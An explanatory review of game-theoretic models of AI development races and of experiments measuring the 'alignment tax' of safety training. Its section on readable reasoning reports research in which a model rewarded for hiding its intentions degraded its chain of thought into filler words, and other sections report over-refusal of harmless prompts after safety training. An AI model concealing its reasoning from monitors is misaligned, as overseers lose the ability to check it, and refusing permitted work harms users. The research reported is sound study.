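A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Rescaling these payoffs to match the adoption rule gives *d* = (1 − *e*)/*e*, so the *d* of 9 used above corresponds to an enmity of only 0.1. At full enmity *d* is 0, and a developer accepts a 10% cut in its chance of winning only if it estimates its own risk at 10% or more.

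In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The model draws capabilities at random between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But disaster also becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 20%, so the risk is 80%.

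Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its own system is and cuts corners anyway, so convincing the sceptics would not by itself make a race safe. The number of competitors also matters, both in this model and in a later one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

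In another version of the model, all teams know one another's capabilities. A sceptic can be added to this version, though the extension is an inference from the model, not one of its published results. If the leading team is ahead by Δ and enmity is *e*, it can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 60%. If the second team believes disaster is impossible, it takes no precautions, so the leader must keep its own safety below 30% to stay in front. The risk of disaster then rises from 40% to 70%, even though the sceptic never wins. At full enmity, adding the sceptic changes nothing, because a rival that feared disaster but thought losing was just as bad would also have been ready to abandon all precautions.

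Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that doesn't know its position gains little on average by cutting corners, but a team that knows it is weak, or just behind, can see what it would gain by taking a risk. Later work gives reason to doubt that this holds generally. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying heavily on any single model, including the one it summarizes.

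### Developers who disagree about how hard safety is

Few race models let developers hold different beliefs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do so in a model of how the price of computing power, or *compute*, affects safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

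*A* and *B* measure how productive the compute is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results grow as a developer buys more compute. *θ* is the severity of the trade-off. A positive *θ* means that a more capable system is harder to make safe, while a negative *θ* means that better performance makes safety easier, as might happen in a market where customers buy only safe products.

A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two races in three. The safety score *s* is the odds that a developer avoids disaster. The probability is therefore *s*/(1 + *s*), so a score of 4 means an 80% chance of safety. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, everyone suffers a loss if there is one, and each developer pays for its compute either way.

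Developers can disagree about the value of *A*. One that believes *A* is high thinks safety takes little spending, much like the sceptic who trusts ordinary methods. Suppose *A* is really 10 and a developer's spending gives it a safety score of 4, so its true risk is 20%. If it believes *A* is 100, it thinks its score is 40 and its risk about 2.4%. With the same spending, a method that multiplies *A* by ten would cut its true risk by nearly 18 percentage points, but the developer expects a cut of only about 2 points. These illustrative figures show why a sceptic undervalues a method even when it accepts that the method works.

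Jensen and colleagues then asked which developer an outsider should help. In their model, they gave one of two developers compute at half price and assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. One developer knew the true value of *A*, and the other thought safety was easier than it is. When the second developer was extremely overconfident, helping the better-informed one was always safer than helping its rival. When the gap in beliefs was smaller, helping the overconfident developer could be safer. They conclude that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious can often do harm.

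The clearest explanation of this reversal comes from a variant of the model in which the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Helping the cautious developer puts pressure on the reckless one, which responds by cutting corners on safety, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that by spending more on safety itself. Helping the reckless developer gives it a lead, so it is under less pressure to spend on performance, while the cautious developer is unwilling to sacrifice much safety to catch up. In many cases, helping the reckless developer is safer.

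Giving the alignment method to one company could have a similar effect if the method also improves performance, because it would then act as a subsidy. This is an inference, since the model doesn't include a holder of the method. If it is right, a holder who joins the slightly more careful of two close competitors might make the other more dangerous.

In the model, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1 as one developer's compute becomes nearly free, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also values having more capable AI sooner may keep spending on performance even after its rivals can no longer compete.

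If one developer is better at turning compute into performance and the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, subsidizing that developer is safer than subsidizing its weaker rival, though subsidizing neither can be safer still. If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, that is, when scaling up spending on safety and performance together makes systems less safe.

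These results are weaker than theorems because Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra. Instead, they had a computer adjust each developer's choices in turn until neither could gain by changing, and they accepted a claim if it held at every combination of settings they tried. They also assumed that developers know each other's beliefs exactly, but real companies often have to guess whether a rival's public worries are sincere.

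### Five developers, one refusal

The result about overconfident developers depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. It fails in the other case Jensen and colleagues considered, where every developer carries its own independent risk whether it wins or loses. The damage from one developer's refusal also depends on which of these assumptions is used.

In a hypothetical race among five equally capable developers, each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster without the alignment method and no chance with it. Using the method lowers a developer's performance by 10%. Four use it and one refuses. If any developer can cause a disaster, the total risk is the refuser's 20%. If only the winner can, the total risk is 20% times the refuser's chance of winning. The refuser's performance is 1 and the others' are 0.9 each, so its chance of winning is 1/4.6, or about 22%, and the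 total risk is about 4.3%.

| Developers refusing | Total risk if each can cause a disaster | Total risk if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 49% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 59% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |

Under both assumptions, most of the risk goes away if four out of five developers adopt the solution. The remaining risk is still alarming if any developer can cause a disaster, and in that case whoever holds the solution has to reach every developer. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for this assumption, since OpenAI had not won any race when it happened. The opposite assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster, fits better if only the first truly powerful system could overwhelm everyone else.

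The tax makes little difference here. Without it, the lone refuser's chance of winning would be 20% and the total risk 4%. But this assumes that a small advantage in performance only slightly improves the odds of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Among equally capable teams, that would be the one that skips the precautions, and the total risk would be 20% under either assumption. So the *t* in the adoption rule is not the same as the extra cost of training. When four rivals refuse the method, a 10% loss of performance lowers a developer's chance of winning from 20% to about 18% in the first model and to zero in the second.

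### When fear of a shared disaster restrains a race

Developers can also respond to danger by slowing down, which gives safety research time to catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. The MIT and Columbia economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) later asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they modelled two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. While the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

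A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival advances. Fudenberg and Koh compress the danger of racing into one number, the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. Three outcomes follow:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which each firm reacts only to the current state of the race, keeps both pacing permanently along the safety threshold.
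- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing at full speed regardless of circumstances does not.

The lower limit is the extra growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If their loss from the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer the race. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the loss from the hazard is larger than that, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

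With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off if both paced. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival has caught up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

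The model assumes that both firms know the same hazard, so applying it to a firm that doubts the hazard is an inference, though part of the original argument carries over directly. A firm that races forever guarantees itself at least the payoff of a joint race, whatever its rival does. If it believes the hazard is 0.05, it expects to gain by abandoning any pacing arrangement. A rival that believes the hazard is 0.9 would have paced with a like-minded partner, but it prefers to race against a firm that always races. One sceptic can therefore cause both firms to race when they might otherwise have paced. A worried firm that is in the lead and puts the hazard above 1 may still slow down alone for a time.

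Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. In one version, a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before anyone can respond. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of hazard, firms keep pacing themselves only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

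This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so knowledge only shows them who might gain by taking a risk. Firms that can respond to each other also use knowledge to deter cheating. But transparency would not restrain a sceptic, because a sceptic believes the effective hazard is below the lower limit, where pacing fails however short the lag.

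A higher *g* favours pacing. With *g* at 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. This offers the holder only limited encouragement, because safety progress in this model protects both firms automatically, without either having to decide whether to use it. A discovery that a sceptic ignores would raise the threshold only for the firms that adopt it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. In its model, pausing carries no risk and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Both states pause if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if neither does. In a third case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In the fourth, a cautious frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

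They stress that a state acts on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, even if it is wrong, and they expect perceptions to keep moving towards caution, citing open letters and opinion polls. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the people who run a laboratory may not share the public's fears. In their model, the laggard races because it is behind and considers the harm from a catastrophe low enough to risk. A laggard that took that harm even less seriously would probably race in more situations.

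### Why one model finds that fear makes no difference

A finance researcher reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first drafted in December 2025, models two players who must each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise a disaster costs each player *D*. The payoffs are

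leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Deploying first is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large the disaster. The disaster's size does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all, which requires *V* to exceed [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*].

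Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. In it, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose, for example, that *I* = 1, *π* = 80% and *S* = 0. A player rushes to deploy once *V* passes 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only when *V* is above 3.75 if *D* is 10, or above 6.25 if *D* is 20. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without changing the threshold for rushing.

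If this is right, it hardly matters whether developers believe in the danger. The conclusion assumes that the probability of disaster is the same whoever deploys, and that a rival will deploy if the player holds back, so holding back does not reduce the danger. The adoption rule behaves the same way if the method does not reduce the risk. If the winner causes a disaster with probability *p*, whoever it is and whether or not it has adopted the method, adoption changes the developer's payoff by −*qt*(1 − *p*), and *d* no longer affects the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down keeps the most advanced system closer to the safety threshold, which lowers the danger for both firms until the rival catches up.

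In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players can settle on mutual restraint when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan argues that these players choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way each player assumes the other will accelerate.

A working alignment method makes the race asymmetric, because a developer that uses it is less likely to cause a disaster than one that does not. Tan models a player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Such a player has an extra reason to deploy first, a *saviour premium* of *D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival). If *D* is 10 and the player rates its own chance of alignment at 90% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 2. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the player would rush even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. The most worried developers may therefore race hardest. A sceptic,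 who thinks both systems are safe, has almost no premium and races only for the prize. A worried developer that really has the method makes everyone safer by winning, but one that only believes its precautions are better adds to the danger.

Tan proposes two remedies, which affect a sceptic differently. The first makes the leader put up money before deployment, ideally twice the cost of the disaster, though no one could afford that sum for a global catastrophe. The paper says the leader loses the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Its equation, however, multiplies the loss by the probability of misalignment. A developer that puts the risk at 0.1% would therefore count a liability of 20 as 0.02 under the equation, but as the full 20 if the loss applied to every uncertified deployment.

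The second remedy is to share the prize. An equal split removes any reason to be first, whatever a developer believes about the danger. A smaller share for the loser may not be enough. If the loser receives a share *S* and the rival is harmless, the adoption rule becomes *p*(1 − *S* + *d*) ≥ *t*(1 − 2*S*). With *t* at 10% and *d* at 9, a developer whose *p* is 0.1% would adopt the method only if the loser received at least about 45% of the prize.

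*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examined whether companies would agree to share in this way through a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the companies value as much as a safe win of their own, the effective enmity between them halves. In the two-team example, starting from full enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to zero when nobody knows the teams' capabilities, and from 67% to 42% when everybody does.

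Bova and colleagues found that companies gain under many conditions from signing a clause that commits them to give up part of the prize, and more often when the race is more dangerous. A sceptic believes the race is safe, so it has less reason to sign. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one sceptic could block it.

### Spending safety on speed

A developer may adopt a safety advance and then use it to take new risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* poses a puzzle in which researchers find a way to align many, though not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every relevant company and government. Yet the systems that companies deploy some years later could still be as risky as before.

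The explanation comes from a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the interactive version, calls the effect *risk compensation*. Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which usually wastes only part of the benefit. Competing AI companies have a stronger motive to take extra risk, because each can get a more capable system in return. A breakthrough that makes a given level of performance safer also lets a company reach higher performance at the old level of risk. If every company does this to stay ahead of the others, the safety gain can disappear. In a rare case, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice, total risk rises.

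In the model, a company that doubts the danger and so cares little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as it practically can. It can't respond to a safety improvement by pushing further, so the improvement reduces its risk. Suppose a careful company tolerates a 2% risk and a careless one runs at its performance limit with a 20% risk. If an advance halves the risk at every level of performance, the careful company can raise performance until its risk is back at 2%, while the careless one stays at its limit and its risk falls to 10%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, but cautions that a discovery might also raise the performance limit, which would cancel some of the gain.

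Offsetting is a bigger problem for partial alignment methods than for complete ones. A developer using a method that removes the risk at every level of capability can build as powerful a system as it likes without bringing the risk back. But if the method works only up to some level, the pressure to outdo rivals will push developers past that level.

The careless company in the example also gets its improvement without having to choose it. Under the adoption rule, a sceptic at its performance limit would reject any method that noticeably reduced its lead, and so would get none of the benefit.

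## Experiments on the cost of alignment and on behaviour in a race

The race models can't establish how much a safety method costs or what people do when it slows them down, so both have to be measured. Researchers have studied both, but the methods they measured were only partial, and the people who raced were volunteers playing for a few pounds.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while he led OpenAI's safety team, sorts alignment taxes by what the developer gives up. A *performance tax* is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. A *development tax* is the money, computing power and staff time that go into aligning the model. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between finishing a raw model and having an aligned version ready to release.

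Leike proposed converting performance losses into computing power, so that they can be expressed in money. If the aligned model needs *T*% more computing power per answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is *T*%. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gave a tax of 40%. A reader of Leike's post pointed out that the model would have written one of the four answers anyway, so the tax is 30%. This matches the formula *f*(*m* − 1), where *f* is the fraction of tasks that need extra answers and *m* is the number of answers written for each of them.

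Leike illustrated the other two taxes with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. He guessed that aligning it cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Aligning GPT-3 caused a delay of about nine months, which later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

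Which tax matters most depends on the race. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made a similar division into performance, cost and date. He imagined a race in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owner gains control of the future. A project building a system twice as capable at half the price would still lose that race if it finished 100 days late. If AI instead takes over the economy over several decades, a delay of 100 days hardly matters, and the outcome depends on cost and performance. The fraction *t* in the adoption rule can therefore come from any of the three taxes, and a method that does not change a model's ability can still take too long for a developer in a close race.

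In ordinary markets, Leike worried most about performance. Customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and ended up with fewer users. He acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

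### What training on human feedback cost

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the tax, or how aligned models can be weaker than unaligned ones. OpenAI then saw the problem in the first version of InstructGPT, which did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the later training.

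On prompts from OpenAI's public testing page, however, human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was given a few examples to imitate but had not been trained to be helpful. By this measure, the performance tax was strongly negative. Leike cautioned that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

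The benchmark losses were also real. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" looks too strong, because Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, and recent results on reasoning models also count against it.

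### What safety training costs a reasoning model

A *reasoning model* writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually add this ability through an extra stage of training, which can weaken the model's existing safe behaviour. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further safety training could restore that behaviour without harming the model's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In one version, DirectRefusal, each reply was a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the replies came from an existing collection called SafeChain and contained long chains of reasoning. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 new prompts it answered harmfully.

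| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, more than the model had gained by learning to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before it learned to reason.

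The results varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only 1 point on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it also improved safety less, cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on that test and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model's score fell so little because a related model had written the SafeChain replies.

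Almost all of the tax here was a performance tax, since the safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. The procedure was deliberately simplified, with safety training added at the end and nothing done to protect the model's reasoning. The 31-point loss therefore reflects a crude method more than safety in general. The test of harm was also broad. For example, the model was supposed to refuse a request for a Spanish swear word.

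The same adjustment can reduce one model's reasoning ability far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method with adjustable alignment strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 reduced a Llama model's score on school mathematics problems from 57.0% to 54.7%, and a similarly sized Qwen model's score from 82.2% to 65.5%. Both models scored several points higher on a test of truthfulness. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen.

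### Removing most of the loss

More careful training can bring the loss close to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning problems at the same time. Each batch of problems gives a *gradient*, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters to do better on that batch. If the safety gradient *g*ₛ and the reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ point partly in opposite directions, the method removes the part of *g*ₛ that works against reasoning:

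adjusted *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − [min(0, *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²] *g*ᵣ

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and *g*ₛ = (−1, 2). The product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is −1, so the adjusted safety gradient is (0, 2). Training still makes the change that improves safety without affecting reasoning, but omits the change that would have harmed reasoning. If the two gradients do not conflict, the formula leaves *g*ₛ unchanged. Reasoning is fully protected only when the steps are infinitely small. For steps of finite size, Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage that grows with the square of the step size.

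They applied the method to DeepSeek models of four sizes. For the three smaller models, they averaged the scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and compared the averages with those of STAR-1, an earlier safety method. For the largest model, they reported only general knowledge scores.

| Parameters | Score before | Score after SAVeR² | Change | Change with STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
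| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| 671 billion | 86.6 | 85.3 | −1.3 | not reported |

The 7-billion model's average on the safety tests rose from 44 to 93. Some capability scores fell, though, which the averages don't show. The same model's score on one of the two coding tests dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, which a company selling a programming assistant would notice. Some of the gains are also tiny. One mathematics test has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and that was the smallest model's whole improvement on it. Sun and colleagues say they eliminate the safety tax, but their figures support a more modest claim, that the average change in capability was too small to matter much. They also ran the comparison with rival methods themselves.

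A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also start refusing harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Users notice this directly, but benchmarks of ability don't measure it. On three sets of such questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7%. After SAVeR² training without any correction for this problem, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99 to 96. STAR-1 refused 35% of the same questions. The questions are deliberately misleading, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but a developer who doubts the danger would count each one as a defect.

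The development tax was larger this time. The smaller models needed eight processors, while the largest needed 1,024 for 500 training steps. Even so, a developer that can afford to build a model that large can also afford this training.

### The price of readable reasoning

A chain of thought also lets people, or other AI models, check how a system reached its answer, but only if the model keeps writing in a way they can follow. Training does not guarantee this. Rewards for correct answers can lead a model to mix several languages in one chain of thought.

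*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment on this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a reward for staying in one language, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With the reward, it stayed consistent, did about as well in mathematics, and did slightly worse in coding. In *Think Natively* (2025), which aims to make models reason in the user's language, removing a similar reward made a small model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English. Both results suggest that rewarding consistent language slightly reduces performance. But consistent language is the easiest part of readability, since a model can write fluent English that leaves out its real reasons.

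*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a more demanding measure, *monitorability*, defined as how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In the 13 evaluations OpenAI built, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor.

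OpenAI then trained a family of models whose initial training differed a hundredfold in computing power. A small model that thought for a long time could come close to the ability of a large model that thought briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. The small model needs more computation per answer and is slightly less able, and OpenAI calls this combined drawback the *monitorability tax*. OpenAI's comparison left out the longer wait for an answer, and each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

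Developers can also improve monitoring after a model has answered, by asking it follow-up questions about what it just did and reading the new chain of thought. OpenAI found that this gave monitors more information. The extra computation is needed only for answers that look suspicious.

For now, developers get much of this readability without trying. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, tracked two large training runs and found no meaningful overall decline. It also explains why one might come. Human language is not the most compact code available, so any penalty for long reasoning rewards a model for saying less or inventing shorthand. When the researchers deliberately rewarded a model for hiding its intentions, its chains of thought first became much shorter and then turned into single filler words such as "Weasel". A developer who doubts the danger could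 make a model's reasoning unreadable without meaning to, by penalizing long answers to save money.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a weak and inconsistent link between how capable a model is and how easy it is to monitor, so better models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. In one case, a small model trained to follow instructions became highly monitorable but lost a substantial part of its ability.

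### Why today's costs may not predict tomorrow's

The methods measured here rely on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Leike expected them to stop working once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI systems to help evaluate the answers, and he noted that the infrastructure for this was still under development. The fall from nine months to three is therefore weak evidence of how long the replacement will take.

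The experiments also measured something narrower than alignment, since both Huang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests from users. A method that makes a far more capable system pursue its developers' intentions might have to do something quite different, such as finding and removing hidden goals, and nobody can infer the cost of such a method from refusal rates.

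Results on short questions are also a poor guide to performance on long tasks. Suppose a safety method lowers an AI agent's chance of completing each step of a task correctly from 99% to 98%. On a single question, the loss is one percentage point. Over 100 steps, if one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success falls from about 37% to 13%. Gains compound in the same way if alignment makes each step more reliable, which is plausible for a system that does what its user wants. None of the experiments above on how safety training affects performance gave models long tasks like this.

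A high tax might still be affordable for AI systems that do alignment research, a use Leike considered, because they do not have to compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11%. He warned that this works only if the next generation's performance tax isn't much higher than the current one's, because otherwise the taxes compound.

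The trend is encouraging for a holder. The worst result in *Safety Tax* was a loss of 31 points, and a year later three of the four models in *SAVeR²* lost only about 1 point or less under a better procedure. The two papers used different models and tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but much of the 31-point loss evidently came from the procedure. A developer that rejects a new alignment method after one trial with a large loss may be rejecting an early version that could be improved.

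### A race in which safety is slow

A low tax helps only if developers respond to costs as the race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that finds people for paid studies, and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technological race. Their main statistical analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

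In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points that round than Safe, whatever the other player did. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

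Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback at the end of the race. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race, while a loser faced no such risk. Throughout the race, players could see their own risk, their rival's last move and both players' positions.

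The Safe option therefore resembles an alignment method that works but carries a heavy tax, since a player who always chose it faced no danger but moved a third more slowly than one who always chose Unsafe. The table shows the expected earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds, calculated from the rules, alongside the choices people made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
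|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61.2 points | 109.2 points | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27.2 points | 103.0 points | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 points | 6.8 points | 99.4 points | 56.4% |

Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones when the maximum risk is 10%, but lose almost everything when it is 90%. Still, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize from a rival who never responds, and at every level of risk it nearly doubles what a careful player would earn from a tie, so a player who fully understands the danger might still play Unsafe.

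### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates of Unsafe play were practically identical. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

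The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members did play Unsafe more often, but this comparison is weak because the groups were recruited at different times, and 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

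The more interesting findings came from exploratory analysis, and they need confirmation by a new experiment because nobody predicted them. The clearest was that people copied each other. In the fullest version of the regression, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.607 (*p* = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, this multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% probability to about 65%.

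The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people often played Unsafe throughout.

The finding in the paper's title is less robust. In the fullest regression, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), so being one step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113).

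Even if the effect is real, fear of losing may not fully explain it. Since only winners could suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe moves at no risk. A company that has fallen behind in AI might reason the same way if it thought only the leader's system could do harm, but not if it thought its own could also cause a disaster.

Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to choose Unsafe more often later, although this association weakened once the analysis included the other factors. Together, the factors explained little of the variation between individual decisions.

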